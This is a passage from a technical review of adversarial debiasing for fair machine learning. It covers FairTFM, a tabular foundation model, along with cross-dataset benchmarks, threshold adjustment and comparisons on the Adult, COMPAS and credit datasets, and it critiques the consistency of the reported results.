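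It was the most widely tested of these methods, with classification, regression and image segmentation (outlining a structure) on text, tables and images. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, it reduced the largest gap in true positive rates between racial groups from 25.6 to 16.7 points, while accuracy fell from 80.1 to 79.2 percent. With LEACE, the gap was 26.3 points. On hospital records, it reduced the gap between racial groups from 23.2 to 15.4 points with no loss of accuracy. In a regression task on those records, however, the average error for the worst-served combination of groups rose from 5.55 to 7.01.

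Mogharabin and colleagues prove that the cleaned representation is independent of the group only as far as the chosen statistics can detect, and they do not claim to avoid the known conflict between erasure and accuracy. *KINDER* aims for marginal invariance, so if it fully succeeded on data with unequal base rates, the bound on error rates would apply to it as it does to adversarial debiasing.

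## A tabular foundation model trained on synthetic data

In most of the experiments so far, the adversary learned from the dataset that the developers wanted to make fair, or from a closely related one. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model called FairTFM against an adversary on 300,000 artificial tables, then applied it to real census, credit and court records without retraining it. This is probably the most direct attempt at adversarial debiasing that isn't tied to a particular dataset.

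### Predicting from a table given as input

An ordinary classifier learns one table by adjusting its weights. A tabular foundation model is trained beforehand on a huge number of tables, so that it learns the general skill of filling in a missing column. A user then gives it some rows with known labels, called the context, and new rows, called queries. The model predicts the queries' labels in one calculation, without changing its weights. The best-known example, TabPFN, was trained once on millions of artificial tables, according to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026). Such models now match or beat carefully tuned decision trees on many datasets.

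A bank that uses a tabular foundation model has no training stage in which to add an adversary, and the unmodified models are not fair. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) found that TabPFN's rate of positive predictions on the Adult census data differed by 17 percentage points between groups. Choosing a context with equal numbers from each group barely improved fairness on the eight datasets they tested.

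### Hiding a column that the user names later

FairTFM's training repeats the same steps on each artificial table.

1. A generator borrowed from an earlier model, TabICL, produces a table of 150 rows with six features and a yes-or-no label.
2. The program picks one feature at random, removes it from the inputs and treats it as the sensitive attribute A. If the feature is a continuous number, the program cuts it into groups of random sizes. For instance, it might give the first group 60 percent of the rows and the second group half of what is left, so that the cuts fall at the 60th and 80th percentiles.
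3. The program splits the rows into context and queries, and hides the queries' labels and sensitive attributes.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a representation Z for each query. One small network predicts Y from Z, and an adversary predicts A from Z through a gradient reversal layer.

As in the method of Ganin and colleagues, a larger λ puts more weight on hiding group membership. Each value of λ needs its own training run, so users can choose among trained models but cannot adjust λ themselves.

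A column that is sensitive in one table is an ordinary feature in another, so always discarding a certain kind of column doesn't help the transformer. It has to use the context rows, which include A, to infer what to hide. For example, if a bank marks gender as the sensitive attribute, the model should suppress gender and the columns that help predict it, but if the bank marks age instead, the same model should suppress age.

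For a new dataset, the user supplies context rows with features, labels and group membership, plus the features of the people to classify. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues designed the model to work without the new people's group membership, which it replaces with a fixed placeholder. The *Model Card* published with the trained models is confusing on this point. It describes the intended use as cases where group membership is known for both the context rows and the new people, and its sample code supplies it for both.

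### Results on 132 tasks

The main test used the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The researchers combined five predictions (such as income above $50,000, employment, or a commute longer than 20 minutes), three sensitive attributes and eight states to make 120 tasks. They reduced race to Black or white and split age at 25. An earlier version of *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, reported only these tasks. The August version added 12 more from six other datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, diabetes patients, law school students and CelebA. The CelebA tasks use a table of the annotators' labels instead of the photographs.

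The table gives averages over tasks. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

| Model | 120 survey tasks: accuracy / AUROC | Gaps in points: parity / equalized odds | 12 other tasks: accuracy / AUROC | Gaps in points: parity / equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 77.0% / 0.801 | 12.1 / 14.5 | 79.3% / 0.828 | 9.7 / 10.6 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 74.4% / 0.760 | 11.6 / 14.4 | 78.0% / 0.803 | 10.0 / 9.9 |
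| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% / 0.754 | 7.7 / 9.8 | 75.2% / 0.803 | 4.9 / 5.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% / 0.743 | 6.3 / 7.6 | 73.4% / 0.780 | 2.1 / 2.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% / 0.731 | 5.9 / 7.2 | 70.8% / 0.737 | 1.1 / 1.5 |

On the 12 added tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had gaps 39 to 50 percent smaller than those of TabPFN v2.5, while its accuracy was 5.2 percent lower and its AUROC 3.0 percent lower. With λ = 25, the gaps were 84 to 89 percent smaller, and both accuracy and AUROC were about 11 percent lower. The reductions in the gaps were smaller on the survey tasks, at 32 to 36 percent for λ = 0.7 and 50 to 75 percent for λ = 25.

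These comparisons probably overstate the price of fairness, because TabPFN v2.5 is a much stronger model to begin with. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) contains an estimate that its developers trained it on at least 40 billion rows. FairTFM's 300,000 tables come to 45 million. (TabPFN v2.5 also has a successor by now, TabPFN-3, which is among the baselines in *TAFFY* (2026).)

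A cleaner comparison is with nanoTabPFN, the small model on which FairTFM is built, trained on the same kind of artificial tables for the same time but without an adversary. On ten real tasks, it reached about the same accuracy as FairTFM at λ = 0.7, while FairTFM's fairness gaps stayed smaller throughout training. This is the best evidence that the adversary itself reduced the gaps, and that a mild adversary lowers accuracy only slightly.

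Some of the printed results for the 12 tasks look wrong, however. FairTFM's equalized odds gap and equal opportunity gap are identical at every value of λ, which does not happen for any other model. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, while the equal opportunity gap is the true positive gap alone. Their averages can match only if the true positive gap was at least as large as the false positive gap in every task and every run. A copying error seems more likely. If the equal opportunity results were copied into the equalized odds column, the reported 47 percent improvement in equalized odds is too high.

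At λ = 25, the parity gap averages 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Twelve tasks and three runs give 36 gaps, and 36 nonnegative numbers with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 7. A misprint could explain the discrepancy, or the gaps could have been recorded as positive and negative values, which would partly cancel in the average and make the model look fairer than it was.

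### Rival methods

*FairPFN* (2025) is the closest forerunner. Its developers also trained on artificial tables, but generated each one from a causal model, a set of rules for which columns influence which. They removed the sensitive attribute's influence to produce a "fair" version of the outcome and trained the model to predict it. The aim is counterfactual fairness, meaning that a person's prediction would stay the same if their group were different. On the 12 tasks, FairPFN was about as accurate as FairTFM at λ = 10, with a larger parity gap (4.5 points) and a much lower AUROC (0.705). On the survey tasks, it had the smallest parity gap of any finished model, 4.3 points, and at 69.0 percent was as accurate as FairTFM at λ = 25. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues describe FairTFM as better than FairPFN on both fairness and performance, but their claim about parity on the survey tasks depends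 on snapshots saved during training. They acknowledge that a user would need validation data to pick a good snapshot.

They also compared FairTFM with exponentiated gradient, which trains a conventional model many times under a fairness constraint and mixes the resulting models at random. With XGBoost and a demographic parity constraint, its smallest parity gap on the 12 tasks was 6.2 points, compared with 4.9 for FairTFM at λ = 0.7. Exponentiated gradient was more accurate, at 77.7 percent against 75.2, but its AUROC was only about 0.70. Random mixing produces coarse scores, which lower AUROC even when the decisions are good.

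This baseline may not have worked as intended. The researchers varied the permitted gap from 1 to 90 points. The unconstrained model's gap was 10 points, so a limit of 90 should have had no effect, yet the gap was still 6.6 points and the AUROC 0.695, almost the same as under the strictest limit. The setting apparently did not loosen the constraint, so the comparison does not show the full range of what the older method can do. With a limit of 2 points, the older method had an equal opportunity gap of 5.4 points, slightly smaller than FairTFM's 5.6, and was 2.6 points more accurate. FairTFM's practical advantage is that it does not need retraining for every task and constraint, as the older method did.

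FairTFM's representation Z can also serve as input to another classifier. On income data from Alabama, XGBoost trained on Z gave trade-offs competitive with those from the original features. The trade-offs were better than with Learning Fair Representations, the clustering method that Edwards and Storkey used as their comparison in 2015, and much better than with Correlation Remover, a Fairlearn tool that subtracts from each column the part that varies linearly with A. XGBoost's predictions were less fair with Correlation Remover than with the raw data.

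Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji had already found why such a simple tool can backfire. Suppose a table records weekly hours as whole numbers and the tool subtracts 4.5 from every man's figure. All the men's hours now end in .5 and all the women's are still whole, so a flexible model can identify everyone's sex. After this treatment, TabPFN recovered the sensitive attribute with 100 percent accuracy on all eight datasets, compared with 64 to 91 percent before. When the researchers transformed only the context rows, TabPFN's accuracy at recovering the attribute fell to roughly chance on most of the datasets, and its predictions became fairer.

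Their own remedy is a serious alternative to FairTFM because it works with an existing model. The remedy trains a separate classifier to predict A and keeps only the context rows for which the classifier cannot rule out either group. On Adult, this cut TabPFN's parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 points and its equal opportunity gap from 8.8 to 3.9, while accuracy fell from 85.7 to 82.1 percent. The published comparisons of FairTFM do not include this remedy.

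### Which criterion the adversary enforces

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of A among people with the same true label. This class-conditional invariance leads to equalized odds. But their adversary receives only Z, not the label, so successful training against it would produce marginal invariance, which leads to demographic parity. The two kinds of invariance coincide only when base rates are equal.

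The researchers did not vary the base rates, and their averages mix tasks where the groups are alike with tasks where they are not. On Adult, exact parity between the sexes would force even the best possible model to be wrong about at least 6 percent of people, and marginal invariance widened the equalized odds gap in the tests of *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*

FairTFM's weakest results fit this account. On the Alabama income task with age as the sensitive attribute, exponentiated gradient gave better trade-offs than FairTFM for equalized odds and equal opportunity, and FairTFM was competitive only on demographic parity. Base rates for income probably differ a great deal between people under and over 25.

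Surprisingly, the average equalized odds gap kept shrinking as λ rose, possibly because the model began to give nearly everyone the same answer, which makes every gap small. Between λ = 0.7 and λ = 25, accuracy on the survey tasks fell by 4.1 points but AUROC fell by only 0.023, so the model still ranked people fairly well while its yes-or-no decisions got worse. Acceptance and error rates for each group would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper gives only the gaps between groups.

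### What a new probe could still find

The researchers tested for leakage by training XGBoost probes on the Alabama income data and averaging the results for gender, race and age. The probes predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.783 from the raw features, 0.746 from nanoTabPFN's representation and 0.542, close to guessing, from FairTFM's at λ = 25. For the label, the AUROC was 0.834 from the raw features, 0.823 from nanoTabPFN's representation and 0.805 from FairTFM's at λ = 0.7. The two FairTFM results come from different models, so they do not show that one model both hid the sensitive attribute and kept that much information about the label.

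The drop to 0.542 is much larger than most adversaries achieved on tweets or X-rays, but the probe was not demanding. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of a test set that held a fifth of the data, which is about 560 to 1,900 examples for datasets of 3,500 to 12,000 people. They used one type of probe, and an average over three attributes can hide a higher figure for one of them.

FairTFM uses a single adversary with the same weights for every table, which avoids training a new one each time. But that adversary takes only Z as input and is not fitted to the individual table. Suppose Z keeps a copy of the "occupation" column, which reveals gender in one table but not in the next. The adversary cannot distinguish the two cases unless the transformer has already inferred the relationship and encoded it in Z, which training discourages. A probe fitted to the first table would learn the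 connection easily. An organisation that wants to share FairTFM's representations therefore needs to fit its own probe on its own data, because the training on artificial tables did not check that data.

### Untested territory

FairTFM accepts only tables, not text or images. Training included artificial attributes with several groups, but all the tests on real data used two, and the released models handle only two groups and yes-or-no labels. They do not cover combinations of attributes such as race and sex. The researchers drew the context and the queries at random from the same table, so their results do not show how the model behaves when the context comes from one hospital or state and the queries from another.

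Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial tables may lack the social structure of real sensitive attributes. They also acknowledge that FairTFM does not beat specialised methods on every measure, especially for age. They expect better trade-offs from a larger model but have not trained one. No other team appears to have published a test of FairTFM between August and early December 2026.

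## Comparisons on many datasets: how the method ranks against others

FairTFM's developers, like most researchers, chose the rivals, datasets and settings used to test their own method. A ranking is more reliable when someone runs many methods under one protocol, with the same data preparation and measures. Studies that have done this for adversarial debiasing mostly use tabular data, and their rankings often disagree.

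### Seven methods on fourteen datasets

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of tables and face photographs for *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark. They wanted to replace comparisons between papers, which had become meaningless. Accuracies reported on the Adult census data, for example, differed by as much as 17 percentage points, and the lowest, about 68 percent, was worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

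The benchmark compares ordinary training with seven fairness methods. Three add a penalty for the gap between groups, one each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Two penalise a statistical measure of dependence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. One of these measures, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), compares every pair of people in a batch and is larger when people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. The last two are adversarial. One adversary takes the prediction Ŷ as input, and the other, from LAFTR, takes the representation Z. Both use gradient reversal, which Han and colleagues chose because it trains more stably, so the benchmark does not test the projection rule of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell.

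For most methods, a stronger setting gave a fairer model, so a developer could choose a point on the trade-off. But the output adversary's results were scattered, and changing its strength did not reliably change its fairness. LAFTR, however, had the steadiest fairness during training of all the methods, perhaps because having to reconstruct the input keeps its encoder from changing abruptly.

HSIC had the best overall trade-off between performance and fairness, although it did worse on photographs than on tabular data. Such a penalty has a practical advantage over an adversary because it is calculated directly from each batch, with no second network that can fall behind the predictor.

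### Datasets without a stable gap

A dataset is useful for ranking fairness methods only if ordinary models trained on it show a clear and repeatable fairness gap. To judge which datasets were suitable, Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each, with different splits and random starts. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, with standard deviations. The equalized odds figure appears to be the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

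| Task and sensitive attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Judged suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs: "attractive", sex | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 70.8 ± 3.2 | Yes |
| Adult: income, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | Yes |
| German credit records, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 18.0 ± 10.7 | No |
| Bank customers, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 10.7 ± 5.7 | No |
| American Community Survey: employment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | No |
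| American Community Survey: moving house, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | No |

The German data cover only 1,000 people. The standard deviation is 6 points, so a method with no effect could easily appear to halve the gap in a single run.

On the employment task, the result depends heavily on the fairness criterion. The model predicts employment for men and women at almost equal rates, so there is almost no demographic parity gap to measure. But the equalized odds gap is large and barely varies between runs. Almost all of it comes from the difference in false positive rates, since the true positive rates differ by only 0.9 points.

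Some popular datasets have worse problems than noise. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, left the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and the German credit data out of their large comparison. Other researchers had found measurement bias in COMPAS, as well as label leakage, meaning that the inputs give away part of the answer. The German credit dataset is small and old (its records date from 1973 to 1975), and its encoding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Other studies, including the Fair Fairness Benchmark, still use sex as the sensitive attribute in these data.

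Adult is larger and cleaner, but its records date from 1994 and it uses a single income cut-off of $50,000. A different cut-off would change both groups' base rates and therefore the minimum error that demographic parity requires, so the methods might rank differently even on the same people. Ding, Hardt and colleagues proposed newer tasks from the American Community Survey in *Retiring Adult* (2021). These tasks have many more rows, but Han and colleagues judged three of the five unsuitable.

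The benchmark's 14 datasets are also less varied than they might seem. They come from only eight sources, and seven of the datasets are surveys by the US Census Bureau.

### Adjusting thresholds on an ordinary model

The simplest alternative to adversarial debiasing keeps the trained model unchanged and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this method. Cruz and Hardt tested the claim and found two common errors in the earlier comparisons.

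Two errors can skew comparisons with the threshold method. First, researchers usually ran it so that error rates matched exactly across groups, while the rival methods left a small gap, which lowers accuracy less. Second, a new method that starts from a more accurate model may win for that reason alone.

Cruz and Hardt's remedy for the second error, which they call unprocessing, works as follows.

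1. Train many models, with and without fairness methods.
2. For each model, find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are underneath any fairness constraint.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after this step.
4. Set that model's thresholds again, this time allowing a gap of at most r, and repeat for many values of r.

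Suppose an ordinary model is 82 percent accurate with a gap of 15 points, and a fairness method's model is 79 percent accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. When the thresholds of the fairness method's model are reset for accuracy alone, it reaches only 80 percent, so its scores are worse than the ordinary model's. Setting the ordinary model's thresholds for a gap of 5 points will therefore probably give more than 79 percent accuracy.

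To count errors of both kinds equally, step 4 minimises

FPR × P(Y=0) + (1 − TPR) × P(Y=1),

subject to the condition that no two groups differ by more than r in either true or false positive rate. Each group can reach only certain combinations of the two rates, depending on how well the model ranks its members. When r is zero, all groups must share one combination, so the groups that the model ranks best have to accept worse results, sometimes through random decisions. Even a gap of 0.05 can let each group stay close to its own best combination and make randomness unnecessary.

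The researchers combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods and tried 50 random settings for each of the 20 combinations. They trained 11,000 models in total, across 11 tests on six datasets. On every test, the most accurate model, once its thresholds were adjusted, matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. That model always used gradient-boosted decision trees. In three of the five main tests it had been trained with a fairness method, so such methods can sometimes improve the scores themselves. One possible reason is extra computation, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary trees.

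None of the five fairness methods was adversarial, although AIF360 and Fairlearn, which supplied four of them, each include an adversarial method. The result probably extends to adversarial debiasing on tabular data. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to equalise error rates. An adversary can make the scores worse, as in the 2018 census test, and adjusting thresholds cannot restore the lost information.

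*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) similarly found that, on Adult, applying decision rules to an ordinary logistic regression gave clearly better trade-offs than a method that balances accuracy and fairness during training without an adversary. The paper attributes at least part of the advantage to limitations of the training method, not to the rules' use of group membership.

Thresholds are not a complete substitute, however, because the decision-maker must know each person's group to apply them. Cruz and Hardt also did not test images or text. Large image networks make too few training errors for an equalized odds adversary to correct. Thresholds might suit these networks because a developer can set them on photographs the network has not seen.

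### Eight methods and a language model on six tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared adversarial debiasing with seven other established methods on Adult, COMPAS and a set of 30,000 credit records. They averaged results over three runs on different splits. The table shows gaps in percentage points and adversarial debiasing's rank among the eight methods, where 1 is the smallest gap.

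| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, ordinary → adversary | Demographic parity gap | Rank | Equal opportunity gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 84.9 → 84.1% | 18.1 → 4.8 | 2 | 9.6 → 21.8 | 8 |
| Adult, race | 84.9 → 84.8% | 9.8 → 2.1 | 1 | 7.7 → 10.7 | 8 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.6 → 65.0% | 28.4 → 34.8 | 8 | 22.1 → 26.9 | 8 |
| COMPAS, race | 64.6 → 65.3% | 28.7 → 13.7 | 5 | 23.6 → 11.3 | 5 |
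| Credit, sex | 81.3 → 81.9% | 2.1 → 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 → 0.7 | 6 (tied) |
| Credit, age | 81.3 → 81.8% | 5.3 → 1.8 | 1 | 3.0 → 0.7 | 1 |

On the Adult dataset, the same trained models rank near the top for demographic parity and last for equal opportunity. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell also found that training tended towards demographic parity until they increased the adversary's strength as training went on. Li and colleagues used the AIF360 toolkit, which does not do this by default.

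The ranks on the credit data mean less because the ordinary model's gap between the sexes was only 2.1 points, and five of the eight methods were within 0.2 points of adversarial debiasing.

The accuracy comparison has the flaw that Cruz and Hardt identified. The ordinary figures average four kinds of model, including random forests, which a standard adversary cannot train. The adversary's figures probably come from AIF360's built-in neural network, so its small gains in accuracy on COMPAS and credit may be due to the different model.

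Data preparation matters at least as much. On COMPAS, Li and colleagues' ordinary models had a parity gap of 28.4 points between the sexes, while Han and colleagues measured 13.4 points on records of the same 6,172 defendants. The adversary in Li and colleagues' study therefore started with about twice the gap.

The study mainly aimed to compare the eight methods with language models. Li and colleagues turned each row of a table into a sentence and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the outcome, usually after showing it 16 examples chosen to reduce bias. On average, the established methods had parity gaps 48 percent smaller and accuracy 11 percent higher. The conclusion held on Adult with GPT-5 and three other stronger models, although newer models have since replaced them.

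Despite those averages, the adversary did poorly in some comparisons. On COMPAS with sex as the attribute, all nine ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini gave a smaller parity gap than the adversary's 34.8 points, including a prompt with no examples (23.6). On Adult, all nine also gave a smaller equal opportunity gap between the sexes than the adversary did.

Li and colleagues also explained that earlier studies had found language models to be fair because those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. On test sets with the natural proportions, the parity gaps were 138 percent larger. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training data helped, but did not make it significantly fairer than the established methods.

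### Four results for the same data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, proposed a new penalty on the difference between groups' scores and compared it with an adversary on Adult. The parity gap was 16.3 ± 7.5 points with the adversary, 2.1 ± 0.9 with their own method and 16.5 ± 0.9 with an ordinary network, so on average the adversary barely reduced the gap. The table lists this result with three others for Adult with sex as the attribute.

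| Study | Accuracy, ordinary → adversary | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell | 86.0 → 84.5% | 17.2 → 10.1 points | 8.2 → 1.1 points |
| Feldman and Peake | 83.2 → 81.2% | 19 → 2 | 29 → 10, reversed |
| Li and colleagues | 84.9 → 84.1% | 18.1 → 4.8 | 9.6 → 21.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 85.6 → 81.6% | 16.5 → 16.3 | 8.4 → 14.2 |

The four teams used different versions and settings, and only Zhang and colleagues tuned theirs for equalized odds. Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. Across Liu and colleagues' runs, the gap varied eight times as much with adversarial debiasing as with the ordinary network. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about one debiased run in six would have a gap below 9 points and one in six a gap above 24. The best of ten runs would typically have a gap of about 5 points, close to Li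 and colleagues' result. A team that published only that run would report a success.

Averaging helps, but three runs are too few for a method this variable. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, their average has a standard error of more than 4 points. If the adversary is as variable on COMPAS, the 6.4-point increase that Li and colleagues found there could be due to chance. The 13.3-point decrease on Adult is probably not due to chance.

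In Liu and colleagues' test, the adversary also lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.831. The model ranked people much worse and was no fairer, so it probably failed to train properly. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a well-tuned adversary can do.

Researchers have more reason to tune a method they propose than to tune its rivals. Liu and colleagues tried 15 strengths for their own penalty, from a millionth to 150, and ten for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5. The narrower range for the adversary could easily miss the best strength, which varies a lot between tasks.

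The result for the paper's own penalty method is uncertain too. It depends on a bandwidth, which sets how close two scores must be to count as similar, and the paper recommends a moderate value such as 10. In a separate test of bandwidths on Adult, a value of 10 gave a parity gap of 20.3 points, larger than the ordinary network's. A value of 1 gave an accuracy of 24.8 percent, about what a model gets by predicting a high income for everyone, but another table in the paper lists 84.7 percent for what seems to be the same setting. Until another team reproduces the gap of 2.1 points, it is weak evidence that the penalty beats an adversary.

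Liu and colleagues also tested the threshold method of Hardt and colleagues, which was 5.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 2.3 points on the same data, and Cruz and Hardt found that thresholds did at least as well as every rival method on other tabular datasets. The size of the loss depends on how closely the method must match error rates across groups. Comparing methods that must match them to different degrees is the other error that Cruz and Hardt described.

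### Twenty thousand loan applications

Alcarva's lending study tests the method on data that other researchers have not used many times. It measures fairness by the approval ratio, the disadvantaged subgroup's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. The sensitive attribute is a guess based on surnames and postcodes.

| Model | Approval ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.734 |
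| Logistic regression, reweighted training data | 0.85 | 0.723 |
| Neural network | 0.58 | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees with an adversary | 0.84 | 0.765 |

The last two rows describe different kinds of model, so the rise in the ratio from 0.58 to 0.84 and the 0.027 drop in AUROC can't be attributed to the adversary alone. The table has a before-and-after comparison only for reweighting, which raised the ratio by 0.18 and lowered AUROC by 0.011.

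The adversary is also hard to interpret. Boosted trees can in principle learn from an adversary that takes their scores as input, because each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. But Alcarva describes an adversary that takes the model's learned representation as input, and boosted trees don't have one in the way that neural networks do.

Some of the reported figures for the ordinary logistic regression contradict each other. An approval ratio of 0.67 and a difference of 5.7 points imply approval rates of about 12 and 17 percent. Only 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted, so a model that rejected so many applicants could classify at most a third of all applicants correctly, yet the reported accuracy is 78.5 percent. The reported Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.162. Predicting a 15.2 percent risk for everyone would give a lower, better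 score of 0.129. These inconsistencies weaken the study's evidence for every method it compares, and other researchers cannot check the data because they are private.

### Findings that recur and findings that flip

The most consistent finding is that training with an adversary can be unstable. Han and colleagues found this in their benchmark and Liu and colleagues found it in their runs, and Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell had warned of it in 2018. The instability seems to depend on the design, since LAFTR was steady on the tables and photographs in Han and colleagues' benchmark. But steady training does not guarantee a good result, and LAFTR's rank in Tan and colleagues' image benchmark varied widely between datasets.

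Simpler methods have also done well in several comparisons. HSIC ranked first in the benchmark on tabular data, and adjusting thresholds matched or beat every other method in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Reweighting did about as well as the adversary on the loan data, though that study may be weak evidence.

The adversary's rank changes most on COMPAS. Li and colleagues ranked it last of eight methods with sex as the sensitive attribute, and fifth with race. Cerrato and colleagues, who used ethnicity, found that an adversary gave the best balance of accuracy and demographic parity on COMPAS of the eight methods they compared.

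A method's side effects can reverse between protected attributes in the same dataset. Liu and colleagues tested four older penalties on the Adult dataset. With sex as the attribute, all four nearly closed the parity gap but widened the equal opportunity gap from 8.4 points to between 12 and 20. With race, they narrowed both gaps, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 9.3 points to between 1 and 3. Li and colleagues' adversary widened the equal opportunity gap for both attributes.
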